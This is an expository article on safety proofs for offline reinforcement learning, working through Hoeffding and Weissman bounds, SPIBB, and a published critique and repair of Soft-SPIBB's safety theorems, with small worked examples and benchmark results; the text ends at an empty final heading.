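# Flaws in safety proofs for offline reinforcement learning, and how to audit them

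## What a safety guarantee for offline reinforcement learning says

Offline reinforcement learning, or batch reinforcement learning, is a family of machine-learning methods that learn how to act from a fixed record of past decisions and their results, without trying anything out. This suits fields where experimenting is slow or dangerous. A hospital, for example, has years of treatment records but cannot let an untrained program experiment on patients. However, nobody sees how good the new way of acting is until someone uses it. Many of the algorithms therefore come with a theorem that the program's output will, with high probability, do no worse than the practice that produced the record, or will stay within a limit on cost. Some of these theorems have turned out to be false, and others rest on assumptions that fail or cover a different program from the one people run.

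### The setting, with a small example

The theory models the world as a Markov decision process. It has a finite set S of states, a finite set A of actions, a probability P(s′|s,a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a reward r(s,a) no larger than R_max in absolute value, and a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1), which multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π assigns each action a probability π(a|s) in each state. The return of a run is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, which is at most R_max/(1−γ). The value V(s) of a policy is its expected return from state s, and the action value Q(s,a) is the expected return of taking action a in state s and then following the policy. J(π) denotes the value of π in the state where runs begin.

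In a simple example, a machine is either working or broken. While it works, an operator can run it slowly, for a reward of 0.8 per step and a 5% chance of breakdown, or fast, for a reward of 1 and a 20% chance. A broken machine stays broken and earns nothing. With γ = 0.9, the value of always running slowly solves V = 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.95 × V, which gives about 5.52. Always running fast is worth 1/0.28, or about 3.57. The baseline policy π_b runs the machine slowly 95% of the time and fast 5% of the time, and is worth about 5.34. The action value of running fast once and then returning to π_b is 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 5.34, or about 4.84.

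The learner is not given these probabilities. It estimates them from a dataset D of transitions (s, a, r, s′) collected under the baseline policy. Let N(s,a) be the number of times action a occurs in state s, and N(s,a,s′) the number of those times the next state is s′. The estimated model replaces P with the observed frequencies N(s,a,s′)/N(s,a) and r with the mean observed rewards. Suppose the dataset contains 100 decisions on working machines, with a fresh machine after each breakdown. The operator chose slow 95 times, which led to five breakdowns, and fast 5 times, which led to none. In the estimated model a fast machine never breaks, so always running fast has an estimated value of 1/(1−0.9) = 10. A search for the best policy in this model will therefore return "always fast", whose true value is a third below that of the baseline policy. Such a dataset is not unusual, since five fast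 steps all avoid a breakdown with probability 0.8⁵, or about one in three.

Such low counts also occur in practice. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2020) cites an earlier finding that the smallest count in the dataset is almost always zero, even on very small tasks.

### The guarantee in symbols

The usual guarantee, in the form that Simão and colleagues give it, is

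Pr[ J(π_D) ≥ J(π_b) − ζ ] ≥ 1 − δ,

where π_D is the policy that the algorithm learns from dataset D, ζ is the allowed loss and δ the failure probability. The randomness lies in the dataset. Another hundred decisions by the same operator would give a different log and perhaps a different policy, and δ caps the share of logs for which the learned policy falls short by more than ζ. The environment, the baseline and δ stay fixed. Plain search in the estimated model does not meet this standard for the machine at ζ = 1 and δ = 0.05, since with five fast trials it goes wrong about a third of the time.

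In the theorem that Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) prove for their algorithm SPIBB in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, the formula for the allowed loss ζ contains values computed from the data, although a number chosen in advance would be preferable. They also define the probability differently, holding the dataset fixed and weighting each possible environment by its plausibility given the data. This is a Bayesian statement and needs a prior. In the version above, δ describes the procedure over many logs, and for any given log the policy either meets the bound or misses it. A firm that applied the procedure to 200 separate logs at δ = 0.05 could have up to ten failures on average.

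Definitions of "improvement" also vary. The formula compares values only in the starting state, while *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) defines a policy improvement as one that holds in every state, which is a much stronger condition.

J is an average over runs, so a policy can satisfy the guarantee even if many individual runs end badly. For example, "always slow" does better on average than the operator's habit, but more than half of the machines under it break within fourteen steps. The guarantee is also relative to the baseline, so it is weak when the baseline is poor. A program that returns the baseline unchanged satisfies it for any δ and any ζ of zero or more. Finally, the theorem covers only the environment that produced the log, so it does not apply if the machines have changed since.

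A limit on expected cost is a separate kind of guarantee. It has the form Pr[ C(π_D) ≤ c ] ≥ 1 − δ, where C(π) is the expected discounted cost of a policy and c is a fixed limit, and it involves no baseline. If each breakdown has a cost of 1, the operator's habit costs about 0.38 and "always slow" about 0.34. Both exceed a limit of 0.3, although the second is a safe improvement on the first. A machine that never ran would meet the limit but earn nothing. Laroche and colleagues call safety in reinforcement learning "an overloaded term", so readers should check which sense a theorem uses before reading its proof.

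### From counts to error bars

A proof has to get from counts in a log to a claim about J. It begins with assumptions: typically a finite Markov process, bounded rewards, a log that really came from the stated baseline, and independent samples. Next it bounds how far each estimated quantity can lie from the truth. The tool for this is a concentration inequality, and the best known is Hoeffding's. For n independent random numbers between 0 and 1 with the same mean, as Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, state it, the sample average lies within

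√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

of the true mean with probability at least 1−δ. For the 95 slow decisions and δ = 0.05, ln(40) is 3.69, and the square root of 3.69/190 is 0.14. The estimated breakdown rate of 0.05 might therefore be as high as 0.19. For the five fast decisions the margin is 0.61, so the log is compatible with a breakdown rate anywhere from zero to 61%. Precision is expensive: a margin of 0.05 takes 738 decisions, and a margin of 0.01 takes 18,445.

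Each of these statements may fail with probability 0.05, and the proof needs all of them to hold at once. By the union bound, the probability that at least one fails is at most the sum of their failure probabilities, whether or not the failures are independent. The proof therefore gives each of K statements a failure probability of δ/K. With two statements, the margins for the machine grow to 0.15 and 0.66. With the worst breakdown rates inside those margins, the value formula gives lower bounds of 2.82 for "always slow" and 1.44 for "always fast". This removes the estimate of 10, but a hundred decisions are too few to certify an improvement. Adding more statements otherwise widens the margins only modestly, because K appears inside a logarithm. Going from one statement to 400 widens a Hoeffding margin by a factor of only 1.62.

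*Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (2024) reduces the union-bound correction further by counting only the state-action pairs that appear often enough in the log, instead of all |S||A| pairs. The reduction can be large, but the number of statements in the union bound then depends on the data, and a proof has to justify that dependence.

In the machine a single number, the breakdown rate, describes what happens after each action. With many possible next states the proof has a whole distribution to bound, and the standard tool is Weissman's inequality. It measures error by the L1 distance, the sum over next states of the absolute differences between estimated and true probabilities, which is at most 2. For n independent samples,

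Pr[ ‖P̂ − P‖₁ ≥ ε ] ≤ (2^|S| − 2) exp(−nε²/2).

The 2^|S| comes from another union bound. The L1 distance is twice the largest gap between the estimated and true probabilities of any subset of states, and there are 2^|S| subsets. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, combine this with a union bound over state-action pairs and get an error bound of √( (2/N(s,a)) ln(|S||A|2^|S|/δ) ) for every pair at once. With 50 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 43, of which the subsets contribute 35. Bounding the L1 error by 0.1 then requires at least 8,591 visits to every pair. At 21 visits or fewer, the bound is vacuous because it exceeds 2, the largest possible L1 distance.

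The bound in *On the Convergence of the Empirical Distribution* (2012) replaces the exponential term with √(|S|/n), but the number of samples it requires still grows in proportion to |S|. For the same 50 states, it requires 12,419 visits. *More for Less* (2023) instead rewrites the process with auxiliary states so that every step has at most two successors.

*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) applies Hoeffding's inequality directly to the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The resulting margin, √( ln(2|S||A|/δ) / (2N(s,a)) ) / (1−γ), has no 2^|S| term. This approach requires the next-state values to be fixed before the samples are drawn. The true value function of a policy chosen in advance meets this condition, but a value function computed from the same log does not, because it depends on those samples. A proof that applies Hoeffding's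 inequality to such a function therefore has a gap. Weissman's inequality avoids this problem because a bound on the L1 distance covers every value function at once.

### When the samples are not independent

Both inequalities need n independent samples, with n fixed in advance. Petrik and colleagues assume exactly that: someone draws N(s,a) samples at each pair. A log of trajectories is different, because what happens at one visit affects whether there will be another. *Variance Reduction Methods for Sublinear Reinforcement Learning* (2018) has a three-state example. From the first state the process moves to the second or the third with probability ½ each; the second always leads back to the first, and the third is a trap. If a long run shows exactly ten visits to the first state, then nine of them led back and the tenth led into the trap. The estimated probability of the trap is 0.1, in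 every log with that count, and the truth is 0.5. (The machine's log escapes the problem only because a fresh machine follows each breakdown.)

Many proofs can still hold despite this. Exactly ten visits has probability 1/1024, and an argument that treats the outcomes at each pair as a sequence drawn beforehand can bound the combined probability of all such misleading logs. But the proof has to include that argument, which is easy to leave out. For example, *Safe Policy Improvement for POMDPs via Finite-State Controllers* (2023) restates Weissman's inequality for m independent samples and then applies it with m equal to a count from the dataset.

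*Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) changes the algorithm instead. It splits the trajectories into two halves, uses the first to estimate how many samples the second will almost certainly contain at least, and draws no more than that number from the second. The drawn samples behave almost as if they were independent. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) uses the same method, and *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) adds a fallback to a reference policy in case the second half contains fewer samples than estimated.

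### From error bars to a safe policy

Suppose that every transition distribution in the estimated model is within ε of the truth and, for simplicity, that the rewards are known. How wrong can the value of a policy be? Petrik and colleagues compare the same policy in two models. At a single step, an error of ε in the transition probabilities shifts the expected value of the next state by at most ε times the largest possible value, R_max/(1−γ). The same error can recur at every later step, and the discounted sum of the steps supplies a second factor of 1/(1−γ). The total is

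E = γ R_max ε / (1−γ)².

With γ = 0.9, R_max = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is 9, while no value can exceed 10. With γ = 0.99, it is 990, while no value can exceed 100. A correct theorem can still give a number larger than any possible value.

The last ingredient is a property of the algorithm's output. Write Ĵ for value in the estimated model. If the error bound holds for both policies, then

J(π_D) ≥ Ĵ(π_D) − E ≥ Ĵ(π_b) − E ≥ J(π_b) − 2E,

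which is the guarantee with ζ = 2E. The outer steps come from statistics. The middle one holds only if the learned policy scores at least as well as the baseline in the estimated model, and an algorithm secures that by maximising Ĵ over a set of policies that includes the baseline. The choice of set also controls E. In the machine, E is huge for any policy that runs fast often, because the log has so little to show about running fast. SPIBB therefore makes the new policy copy the baseline's probability for every action with a count below some threshold. With a threshold of 20 it would leave fast running at 5% and return the operator's habit unchanged, which is dull and safe.

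Counts stop being useful when there are so many states that the log hardly visits any of them twice. Algorithms for such problems fit a function, often a neural network, to the action values, and their theorems rest on three further conditions:

- Data coverage means that the dataset contains, often enough, the states and actions that a given policy would reach. Some theorems require this for one policy and others for all of them.
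- Realizability means that the class of functions on offer includes the true action-value function.
- Completeness means that if one takes any function in the class and computes from it the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state, the result is again in the class.

Each of these assumptions matters. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) reviews results showing that without coverage, no algorithm can succeed on all such tasks with a reasonable amount of data, even when realizability or completeness holds. Enlarging the function class can break completeness, so a bigger network won't necessarily fix a violation. Jiang and Xie describe a standard method that can diverge without completeness, even with unlimited data and a realizable class.

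### Where a claim can fail

There are seven ways a safety theorem can fail to guarantee the safety of a policy in use, and published proofs have failed in some of them. The theorem may be weaker than readers think, for instance if it bounds an average over states when they need a bound for every state. Its assumptions may be false for the log in question. An inequality in the derivation may be false. The algorithm's output may lack a property the proof needs, perhaps because the program only approximates the maximisation. The bound may be vacuous at the chosen settings, for example when the count threshold is far below what the theorem requires. The code may compute something other than the published formula. The data may also differ from what the proof supposes, if several policies produced the log or if someone had already used it to choose the settings.

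## Soft-SPIBB: a published safety proof found unsound

Soft-SPIBB is an algorithm for finite Markov decision processes, and its published safety claim has four of these faults. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes introduced it in 2019 as a successor to SPIBB, in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*. The abstract describes it as taking more risks on uncertain actions while "remaining provably-safe". In 2022, Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues argued in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches on Discrete Markov Decision Processes* that neither of the 2019 paper's two theorems covers the algorithm. They then gave the full argument in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022), together with a repaired algorithm and a test of how useful its guarantee is.

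### An error budget for every state

Soft-SPIBB has no count threshold like SPIBB's. The new policy may differ from the baseline anywhere, but every difference uses up part of a budget, and a difference on a rarely tried action uses up more. In every state s the policy π must satisfy

Σ_a e(s,a) |π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)| ≤ ε,

where ε is the budget and e(s,a) is an error function that shrinks as the count N(s,a) grows. SPIBB is the special case with an infinite error for rare actions and an error of ε/2 for all others.

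The 2019 paper works with two error functions:

e_P(s,a) = √( (2/N(s,a)) ln(2|S||A|2^|S|/δ) )

e_Q(s,a) = √( (2/N(s,a)) ln(2|S||A|/δ) )

The first, e_P, is Weissman's bound on the transition distribution again, with a slightly larger logarithm. The second, e_Q, multiplied by V_max, should bound the error in the baseline's action value Q(s,a) when the program computes it in the estimated model. V_max is the largest absolute value a policy can have, which is at most R_max/(1−γ). The missing 2^|S| makes e_Q smaller than e_P. With 50 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.05, e_P is 2.2 times as large as e_Q at every count, so the same budget allows 2.2 times as much change under e_Q.

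For the 95 slow and 5 fast decisions in the machine's log, with two state-action pairs and δ = 0.05, e_Q is 0.30 and 1.32 respectively. Shifting a share m of the decisions from slow to fast changes both probabilities by m, which uses 1.63m of the budget. A budget of 0.1 lets the program raise fast running from 5% to about 11%. It will do so because no fast machine broke in this log, and the policy's true value will drop from 5.34 to 5.14. That loss is small given how misleading the log is, and the idea behind the algorithm is sensible.

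The program starts from the baseline and repeats two steps. It computes the action values of the current policy in the estimated model, then looks in each state for the policy with the highest expected action value that the budget allows. It stops when the action values no longer change. Exact-Soft-SPIBB solves the second step as a linear program. Approx-Soft-SPIBB moves probability from the lowest-valued action to the action with the largest gain per unit of error, until the budget runs out. In the 2019 experiments the exact version was slightly better on average, slightly worse in the bad runs and much slower, so most later work concerns the approximate one.

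### The two theorems

Theorem 1 needs a policy that respects the budget under e_Q and is also "advantageous". A policy is advantageous if, in every state of the estimated model, following it for one step and the baseline from then on is worth at least as much as following the baseline throughout. For such a policy the theorem promises, with probability at least 1−δ and in every state s,

V^π(s) − V^{π_b}(s) ≥ −ε V_max / (1−γ).

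With ε = 0.1, the permitted loss for the machine is 0.1 × 10 / 0.1 = 10, which is the most any policy could earn on it. Reducing the permitted loss to 1 requires ε = 0.01, which lets the program shift only 0.6% of the decisions from slow to fast.

The authors considered the advantage condition too conservative and proved a second theorem without it. Theorem 2 applies to any policy that respects the budget under the larger error function e_P:

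V^π(s) − V^{π_b}(s) ≥ V̂^π(s) − V̂^{π_b}(s) − 2‖d(·|s) − d̂(·|s)‖₁ V_max − (1+γ) ε V_max / ((1−γ)²(1−κγ)).

The hats mark quantities in the estimated model, and d(s′|s) is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ under the baseline, starting from s. The constant κ comes from an assumption, which the authors call Assumption 1. It requires a κ smaller than 1/γ such that, for every state-action pair,

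Σ_{s′,a′} P(s′|s,a) π_b(a′|s′) e_P(s′,a′) ≤ κ e_P(s,a).

In words, the expected error one step ahead is at most κ times the error at the current step. The proof needs this because an action value can be wrong through errors in both the estimated distribution of the next state and the estimated values of what follows, which are discounted by γ. If errors grow by at most a factor κ per step, the contributions of successive steps are at most proportional to 1, κγ, (κγ)² and so on, which sum to 1/(1−κγ). If κγ reaches 1, the sum diverges and there is no bound.

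### Errors grow where paths branch

The assumption fails even in very simple processes. Scholl and colleagues consider a single state with one action, which leads to one of n final states with equal probability. Take n = 2 and γ = 0.95, and suppose the log contains 100 runs, 50 ending in each final state. The two error functions have the same logarithm, so only the counts matter, and the error at each final state is √(100/50) = √2 = 1.41 times the error at the start. The assumption allows at most 1/0.95 = 1.05. If the runs split 90 to 10 instead, the average ratio rises to 2.11.

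More data does not help, because the ratio depends only on how the visits are divided among the successors. A million runs split evenly between two successors still give a ratio of 1.41. The paper proves with Jensen's inequality that the ratio is at least √n for n successors. Two successors are therefore enough for any γ above 0.707, and adding successors covers smaller values, with five being enough for γ = 0.5.

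The successors in the example are final states, where nobody takes an action. The original paper defines N(s,a) by the transitions that leave a pair, so a final state has a count of zero or no count at all, while Scholl and colleagues count arrivals. A strict reader could therefore drop the final states from the sum, and the inequality would then hold trivially. The objection disappears if each successor has one action that leads to a common final state. Every run then enters and leaves one of the two successors, so their counts are 50 and 50 under either convention, and the ratio at the start is again 1.41. The ratio is also the same if the process returns to the start instead of ending.

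The problem also occurs when the environment is deterministic. Suppose an action always leads to the same next state, no other state-action pair leads there, and the baseline chooses evenly between two actions there. Each action in the next state then has half the count of the original pair, so the ratio is again √2. With four actions, it is 2. A deterministic baseline would avoid this problem, but its log would contain no data on any other action.

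The assumption is hard to satisfy in general. The state-action pair with the highest count in the log has the smallest error, so every pair that can follow it has an error at least as large, and the average ratio is at least 1 unless the run may end there. At γ = 0.95, the ratio must therefore lie between 1 and 1.05, so the pairs that follow must have been visited almost as often as the most common one, roughly within 10%. If the baseline could take an action in the next state that the log doesn't contain, that pair's error is infinite and the assumption fails. Small logs normally have such missing pairs.

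Scholl and colleagues also looked for cases in which the assumption holds. They used the random-MDP benchmark of the original paper, which generates a new process with 50 states and 4 actions for every run. They found no baseline policy and dataset that satisfied the inequality at every pair for any discount factor above 0.6, and the benchmark itself uses γ = 0.95. They report this in one sentence, without the number of baselines and datasets they tried. The failed search doesn't prove that no such case exists, but it agrees with the argument from the most common pair.

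### Is a conditional theorem refuted?

The counterexample does not refute Theorem 2 of the 2019 paper, because the theorem has the form "if A, then B" and the counterexample shows only that A is sometimes false. The paper's introduction also qualifies its guarantees with "under some assumptions", though the abstract does not. Scholl and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they write that the assumption does not hold for any γ between 0 and 1. They prove that for each such γ there is a process in which it fails.

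The reply successfully defends the theorem, but not the safety claim. Someone who wants to use the algorithm in a hospital has to know whether A holds there, but A contains the true transition probabilities, which are unknown. One could check A with the estimated probabilities instead, but the theorem does not cover that substitution.

The assumption also depends on the log, which makes the probabilistic guarantee weaker than it looks. Theorem 2 can only guarantee that, with probability at least 1−δ, either the assumption fails or the bound holds. Suppose that the assumption holds for one log in fifty. With δ = 0.05, the bound could fail for every one of those logs without contradicting the theorem, because they make up only 2% of the total. A condition on the environment alone would avoid this problem.

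(Anyone who compares the papers should know that the correction has misprints of its own. It prints the visitation term of Theorem 2 with a plus sign, which would turn a source of error into a gain, and it has |A| in place of |S| in the exponent of e_P. The counterexample is unaffected, since the logarithm cancels.)

### Hoeffding's inequality without an average

Theorem 1 does not use the assumption. It relies on the claim that e_Q times V_max bounds the error in the baseline's action value. The appendix of the original paper derives this bound by dividing the difference between the true and estimated action values by 2V_max and applying Hoeffding's inequality with n = N(s,a). However, Hoeffding's inequality applies to an average of n independent random numbers, and the action value in the estimated model is not such an average. The program computes it from the mean reward at (s,a), the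 estimated transition probabilities at (s,a), and the estimated values of all the states that follow. The count N(s,a) indicates how accurately the log determines the reward and transition probabilities at (s,a), but gives little information about the accuracy of the later states' values.

Scholl and colleagues put this cautiously: they do not know how one could apply Hoeffding's inequality to this quantity. A small calculation shows that for some datasets the claimed bound is simply false. Let action a lead from s to s′ with certainty and without reward. In s′ there is one action, which pays +1 or −1 at even odds and ends the run. The true action value of (s,a) is 0. Now suppose that the dataset consists of separate transitions, 10,000 of them from (s,a) and one from s′. The estimated model takes the one observed reward for the mean, so with γ = 0.95 the estimated action value is either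 0.95 or −0.95. With two state-action pairs and δ = 0.05,

e_Q(s,a) = √( (2/10,000) × ln 80 ) = 0.03.

No return in this process exceeds 1 in size, so we can set V_max to 1, which gives an error bound of 0.03. The looser V_max of R_max/(1−γ) = 20 gives a bound of 0.59. The actual error is 0.95 in every possible dataset of this shape, so the inequality always fails, although it is supposed to fail with a probability of at most 0.05.

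Such a lopsided dataset cannot occur if the log contains complete trajectories. Every visit to s is then followed by a visit to s′, so the log has 10,000 rewards from s′ and the estimated action value is the average of 10,000 independent returns. Hoeffding's inequality therefore does apply in this small process. The calculation refutes the paper's inequality for a dataset of transitions, which is how the paper defines its data, but leaves open whether something similar holds for complete trajectories, which its experiments use. The printed proof does not settle that question. It refers to Petrik and colleagues for the method, and their assumption of a chosen number of samples at each state-action pair allows the lopsided dataset.

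An earlier workshop paper, *Soft Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2018), suggests where the tighter error function came from. It justifies the function by the use of a Monte Carlo estimator, which averages observed returns. Hoeffding's inequality applies to such an average if the returns are independent. But the workshop paper's algorithm already took its action values from the estimated model, and the 2019 paper no longer mentions the estimator. The workshop paper also claimed less than the 2019 paper, calling the method empirically safe and giving no safety theorem.

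A similar step occurs in the proof of Proposition 3 in the 2019 paper. This proposition bounds the visitation term ‖d(·|s) − d̂(·|s)‖₁ of Theorem 2 by

(1/(1−γ)) √( (2/N(s)) ln(2^|S|/δ) ),

where N(s) is the number of recorded transitions from s. The printed proof applies Weissman's inequality as if d̂ were the observed distribution of N(s) independent samples, scaled up by 1/(1−γ). But d̂ comes from the estimated transition probabilities in all the states along the way, some of which the log may hardly contain. This is a gap in the proof, and it does not by itself make the proposition false. A safer route is the argument by which an error in the transition probabilities recurs at every step. It bounds the visitation term by γ/(1−γ)² times the largest transition error in any state, so the least visited state determines the result.

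### The second round of improvement

Even with a correct error bound, Theorem 1 would not cover the algorithm, because the theorem requires an advantageous policy and the algorithm guarantees one only in the first round of improvement. In that round, it maximises the baseline's action values over a set of policies that includes the baseline. From the second round on, it maximises the action values of the previous round's policy instead, so the resulting policy may not be advantageous.

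For example, suppose that in state x one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, while another gives no reward and leads to state y. In y, a good action gives a reward of 2 and a bad one gives nothing, and both end the run. The baseline picks the good action only 10% of the time, so y is worth 0.2 under the baseline, and with γ = 0.95 going there from x is worth 0.19. Suppose also that the log is large enough for the budget to permit any change. In the first round, the program switches to the good action in y and to the immediate reward in x. In the second round, y is worth 2 and going there is worth 1.9, so the program switches to going to y. The resulting policy is the best one. But under the baseline's action values, its choice in x is worth 0.19 and the alternative is worth 1, so the policy is not advantageous and Theorem 1 does not apply to it. The condition excludes every plan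 that is better only because the policy also changes in later states.

The original authors knew this. A remark in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* restricts the theorem to versions that perform a single round, and in discussing their experiments the authors concede that the full versions have weaker theoretical guarantees. Yet the description of Approx-Soft-SPIBB states that it falls under the bounds of both theorems, and the conclusion speaks of proofs of safety for it. A reader who stopped at the abstract and the conclusion would have come away with the wrong idea. The experiments included the single-round version of Approx-Soft-SPIBB as well. It was no safer in practice and fell behind on large datasets, which gave users a good reason to prefer the version without the theorem. (The single-round version is not quite in the clear either, because its proof relies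 on the faulty bound for e_Q.)

### The repair

Scholl and colleagues repair Theorem 1 with two changes. They estimate the baseline's action value by the plain average of the discounted returns that followed each visit to (s,a) in the log, written Q̂_D(s,a). And they add a constraint to every round of improvement: in each state,

Σ_a Q̂_D(s,a) π(a|s) ≥ Σ_a Q̂_D(s,a) π_b(a|s).

The resulting algorithm, Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, keeps a second running total so that no shift of probability violates this inequality. Any policy that satisfies both constraints then has, with probability at least 1−δ, a value of at least V^{π_b}(s) − ε G_max/(1−γ) in every state s. G_max bounds the size of a single return. It replaces V_max, which bounds only expected returns, because Hoeffding's inequality requires a bound on each number being averaged.

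The proof is short. It starts from an exact identity for the difference between two policies:

V^π(s) − V^{π_b}(s) = Σ_{s′} d^π(s′|s) Σ_a Q^{π_b}(s′,a) [π(a|s′) − π_b(a|s′)],

where d^π counts discounted visits under the new policy. Now write Q^{π_b} as Q̂_D plus an error. The part with Q̂_D is never negative, because the added constraint makes the inner sum at least zero in every state. In the other part, the error at each pair is at most e_Q(s′,a) G_max, so the budget limits the inner sum to ε G_max, and the discounted visits add up to 1/(1−γ). This gives the bound.

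This argument uses only the baseline's action values, and the log contains direct observations of those. It does not use the estimated model, so errors in the model cannot compound, and the assumption about the next step is not needed. The program still uses the model to choose among the permitted policies, but if the model is bad, the guarantee still holds and the chosen policy may simply fail to improve on the baseline. The drawback, as in the last example, is that the program cannot choose a plan that gives up something in x to exploit a change in y, except where the estimates happen to favour it.

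Scholl and colleagues then tested how useful the guarantee is. They used Wet Chicken, a benchmark in which a boat drifts towards a waterfall on a river of 5 × 5 cells. The reward rises as the boat gets closer to the edge, but a boat that goes over starts again at the far end. There are five actions, and turbulence makes their effects uncertain. The baseline policy steered for the middle of the river, acted at random 20% of the time, and had a performance of 29.5. The best possible policy reaches 43.1, and a policy that always acts at random reaches 20.7.

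The returns lie between 0 and 80, so G_max is 40 after centring. With γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.01, the permitted loss is 0.01 × 40 / 0.05 = 8, and the guaranteed performance is 21.5. That is barely better than acting at random, yet the constraint still leaves the program little room to change its behaviour. At δ = 0.01, if two actions have 1,000 recorded uses each, the program may shift only 3.5% of the decisions between them. The experiments therefore included a second error function, based on an inequality of Maurer and Pontil, which accounts for the observed variance of the returns and is tighter when that variance is low. They also included DUIPI, an older method that lowers each action value by a multiple of its estimated standard deviation. The table gives the mean performance over the worst 1% of 10,000 runs.

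| Steps in the log | Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, Hoeffding | Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, Maurer and Pontil | DUIPI | Bound for DUIPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| 10,000 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 26.5 |
| 50,000 | 30.1 | 30.3 | 29.7 | 28.2 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 500,000 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

The bound for both versions of Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB is 21.5 in every row because it depends on ε and not on the data. Even with a million steps, which is a lot for a problem with 125 state-action pairs, the Hoeffding version closes only a fifth of the gap between the baseline and the optimum. Halving ε raises the guarantee to 25.5 but lowers the result at a million steps to 30.9 for the Hoeffding version and 33.2 for the version with the other inequality. DUIPI looks much better on large logs, but its guarantee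 is of a different and weaker kind, because its bound assumes normally distributed action values, uses a first-order approximation and ignores correlations between state-action pairs.

### One long trajectory

The repaired theorem requires the returns in each average to be independent, as Scholl and colleagues state. Their Wet Chicken experiment violates this condition because the benchmark has no episodes and each log is one long trajectory. If the boat visits the same state-action pair at time t and again k steps later, the first return includes the entire second return, multiplied by γ^k. With γ = 0.95, that weight is 0.77 for visits five steps apart and doesn't fall below 1% until they are 90 steps apart. At that spacing, a log of 5,000 steps has room for about 55 visits to any one pair, and a log of a million steps has room for about 11,000. The proof sets n equal to the full count N(s,a),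 so e_Q is too small for pairs that the boat visits every few steps.

For this point, Scholl and colleagues cite a master's thesis, *Evaluation of Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Scholl, 2021), which discusses the "(approximate) independence" of the returns. But the inequality in the proof has no approximate version, so dependent samples would need a different inequality with a smaller effective count. If the log consists of separate episodes, a simpler fix is to use only the return after the first visit to a pair in each episode. Those returns are independent, and n becomes the number of episodes that contain the pair.

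The bounds held in every run of the experiment, and the paper suggests that they may be too loose. This result is not evidence that the dependence is harmless, because a floor eight points below the baseline would hold despite a large mistake in e_Q, particularly when ε is so small that the policy barely differs from the baseline. The repaired theorem is sound, but the table's figures for Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB come from an experiment that does not meet the theorem's conditions.

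### The settings people use

In any case, none of these theorems would have guaranteed anything in the experiments that made Soft-SPIBB attractive. Scholl and colleagues chose the settings for their comparison of algorithms by searching for the best performance. On the random MDPs, this search selected δ = 1 and ε = 2 for Approx-Soft-SPIBB. Since δ is the failure probability, the guarantee may always be false at δ = 1. Even ignoring that, Theorem 1 permits a loss of 2V_max/(1−0.95) = 40V_max, while the values of two policies can never differ by more than 2V_max. The last term of Theorem 2 is at least 1,560V_max, whatever κ is. At γ = 0.95, ε has to be below 0.1 for the bound in Theorem 1 to be smaller than 2V_max.

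The budget also does little at these settings. With 50 states, 4 actions and δ = 1, e_Q falls below 1 once a state-action pair has 12 visits. The action probabilities of two policies differ by at most 2 in total in any state, so a budget of 2 permits every policy once each of the four actions has 12 recorded uses. The algorithm is then ordinary search in the estimated model, constrained only in states where some action has few recorded uses. Nadjahi and colleagues had already used δ = 1 in the workshop paper, where they tried ten values of ε between 0.01 and 5 and found the method no longer safe at 5.

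Soft-SPIBB performed well in experiments despite its unsound proof. The random-MDP benchmark gives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, and its baselines perform 90% of the way from random to optimal. After generating the baseline, the benchmark adds a second goal that the baseline does not aim for, which leaves room for improvement. Over 10,000 runs, algorithms that lower the value of uncertain actions had better averages than those that restrict the set of policies, such as Soft-SPIBB. The policy-restricting algorithms had better 1%-CVaR on small datasets, and only DUIPI beat them on large ones. In the 2019 paper, Approx-Soft-SPIBB fell slightly below the baseline in the worst 0.1% of runs only when the baseline was strong and the dataset had fewer than 20 trajectories. Its neural-network version, which has no theorem, was tested on a simulated helicopter in 300 training runs. With 10,000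 transitions, its worst 10% of runs did better than the baseline did on average.

The best of the whole SPIBB family on both benchmarks was another algorithm without a proof. Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, which Scholl and colleagues propose as a heuristic, charges the budget only for increases in probability:

Σ_a e(s,a) max(0, π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)) ≤ ε.

The policy can then take an uncertain action less often without penalty. Approx-Soft-SPIBB came second, with the repaired Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB slightly behind it. That small difference measures only the effect of the extra constraint, because Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB also ran with δ = 1 and ε = 2 in this comparison, which made its own bound vacuous. The table above shows how much performance is lost in exchange for a non-vacuous bound.

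These results are evidence that the method behaves well, but only on two small simulated problems, with settings tuned on those same problems. The tuning required measuring the learned policy's true performance over thousands of runs. A hospital cannot do that, which is why it would want a theorem.

### How the claim spread

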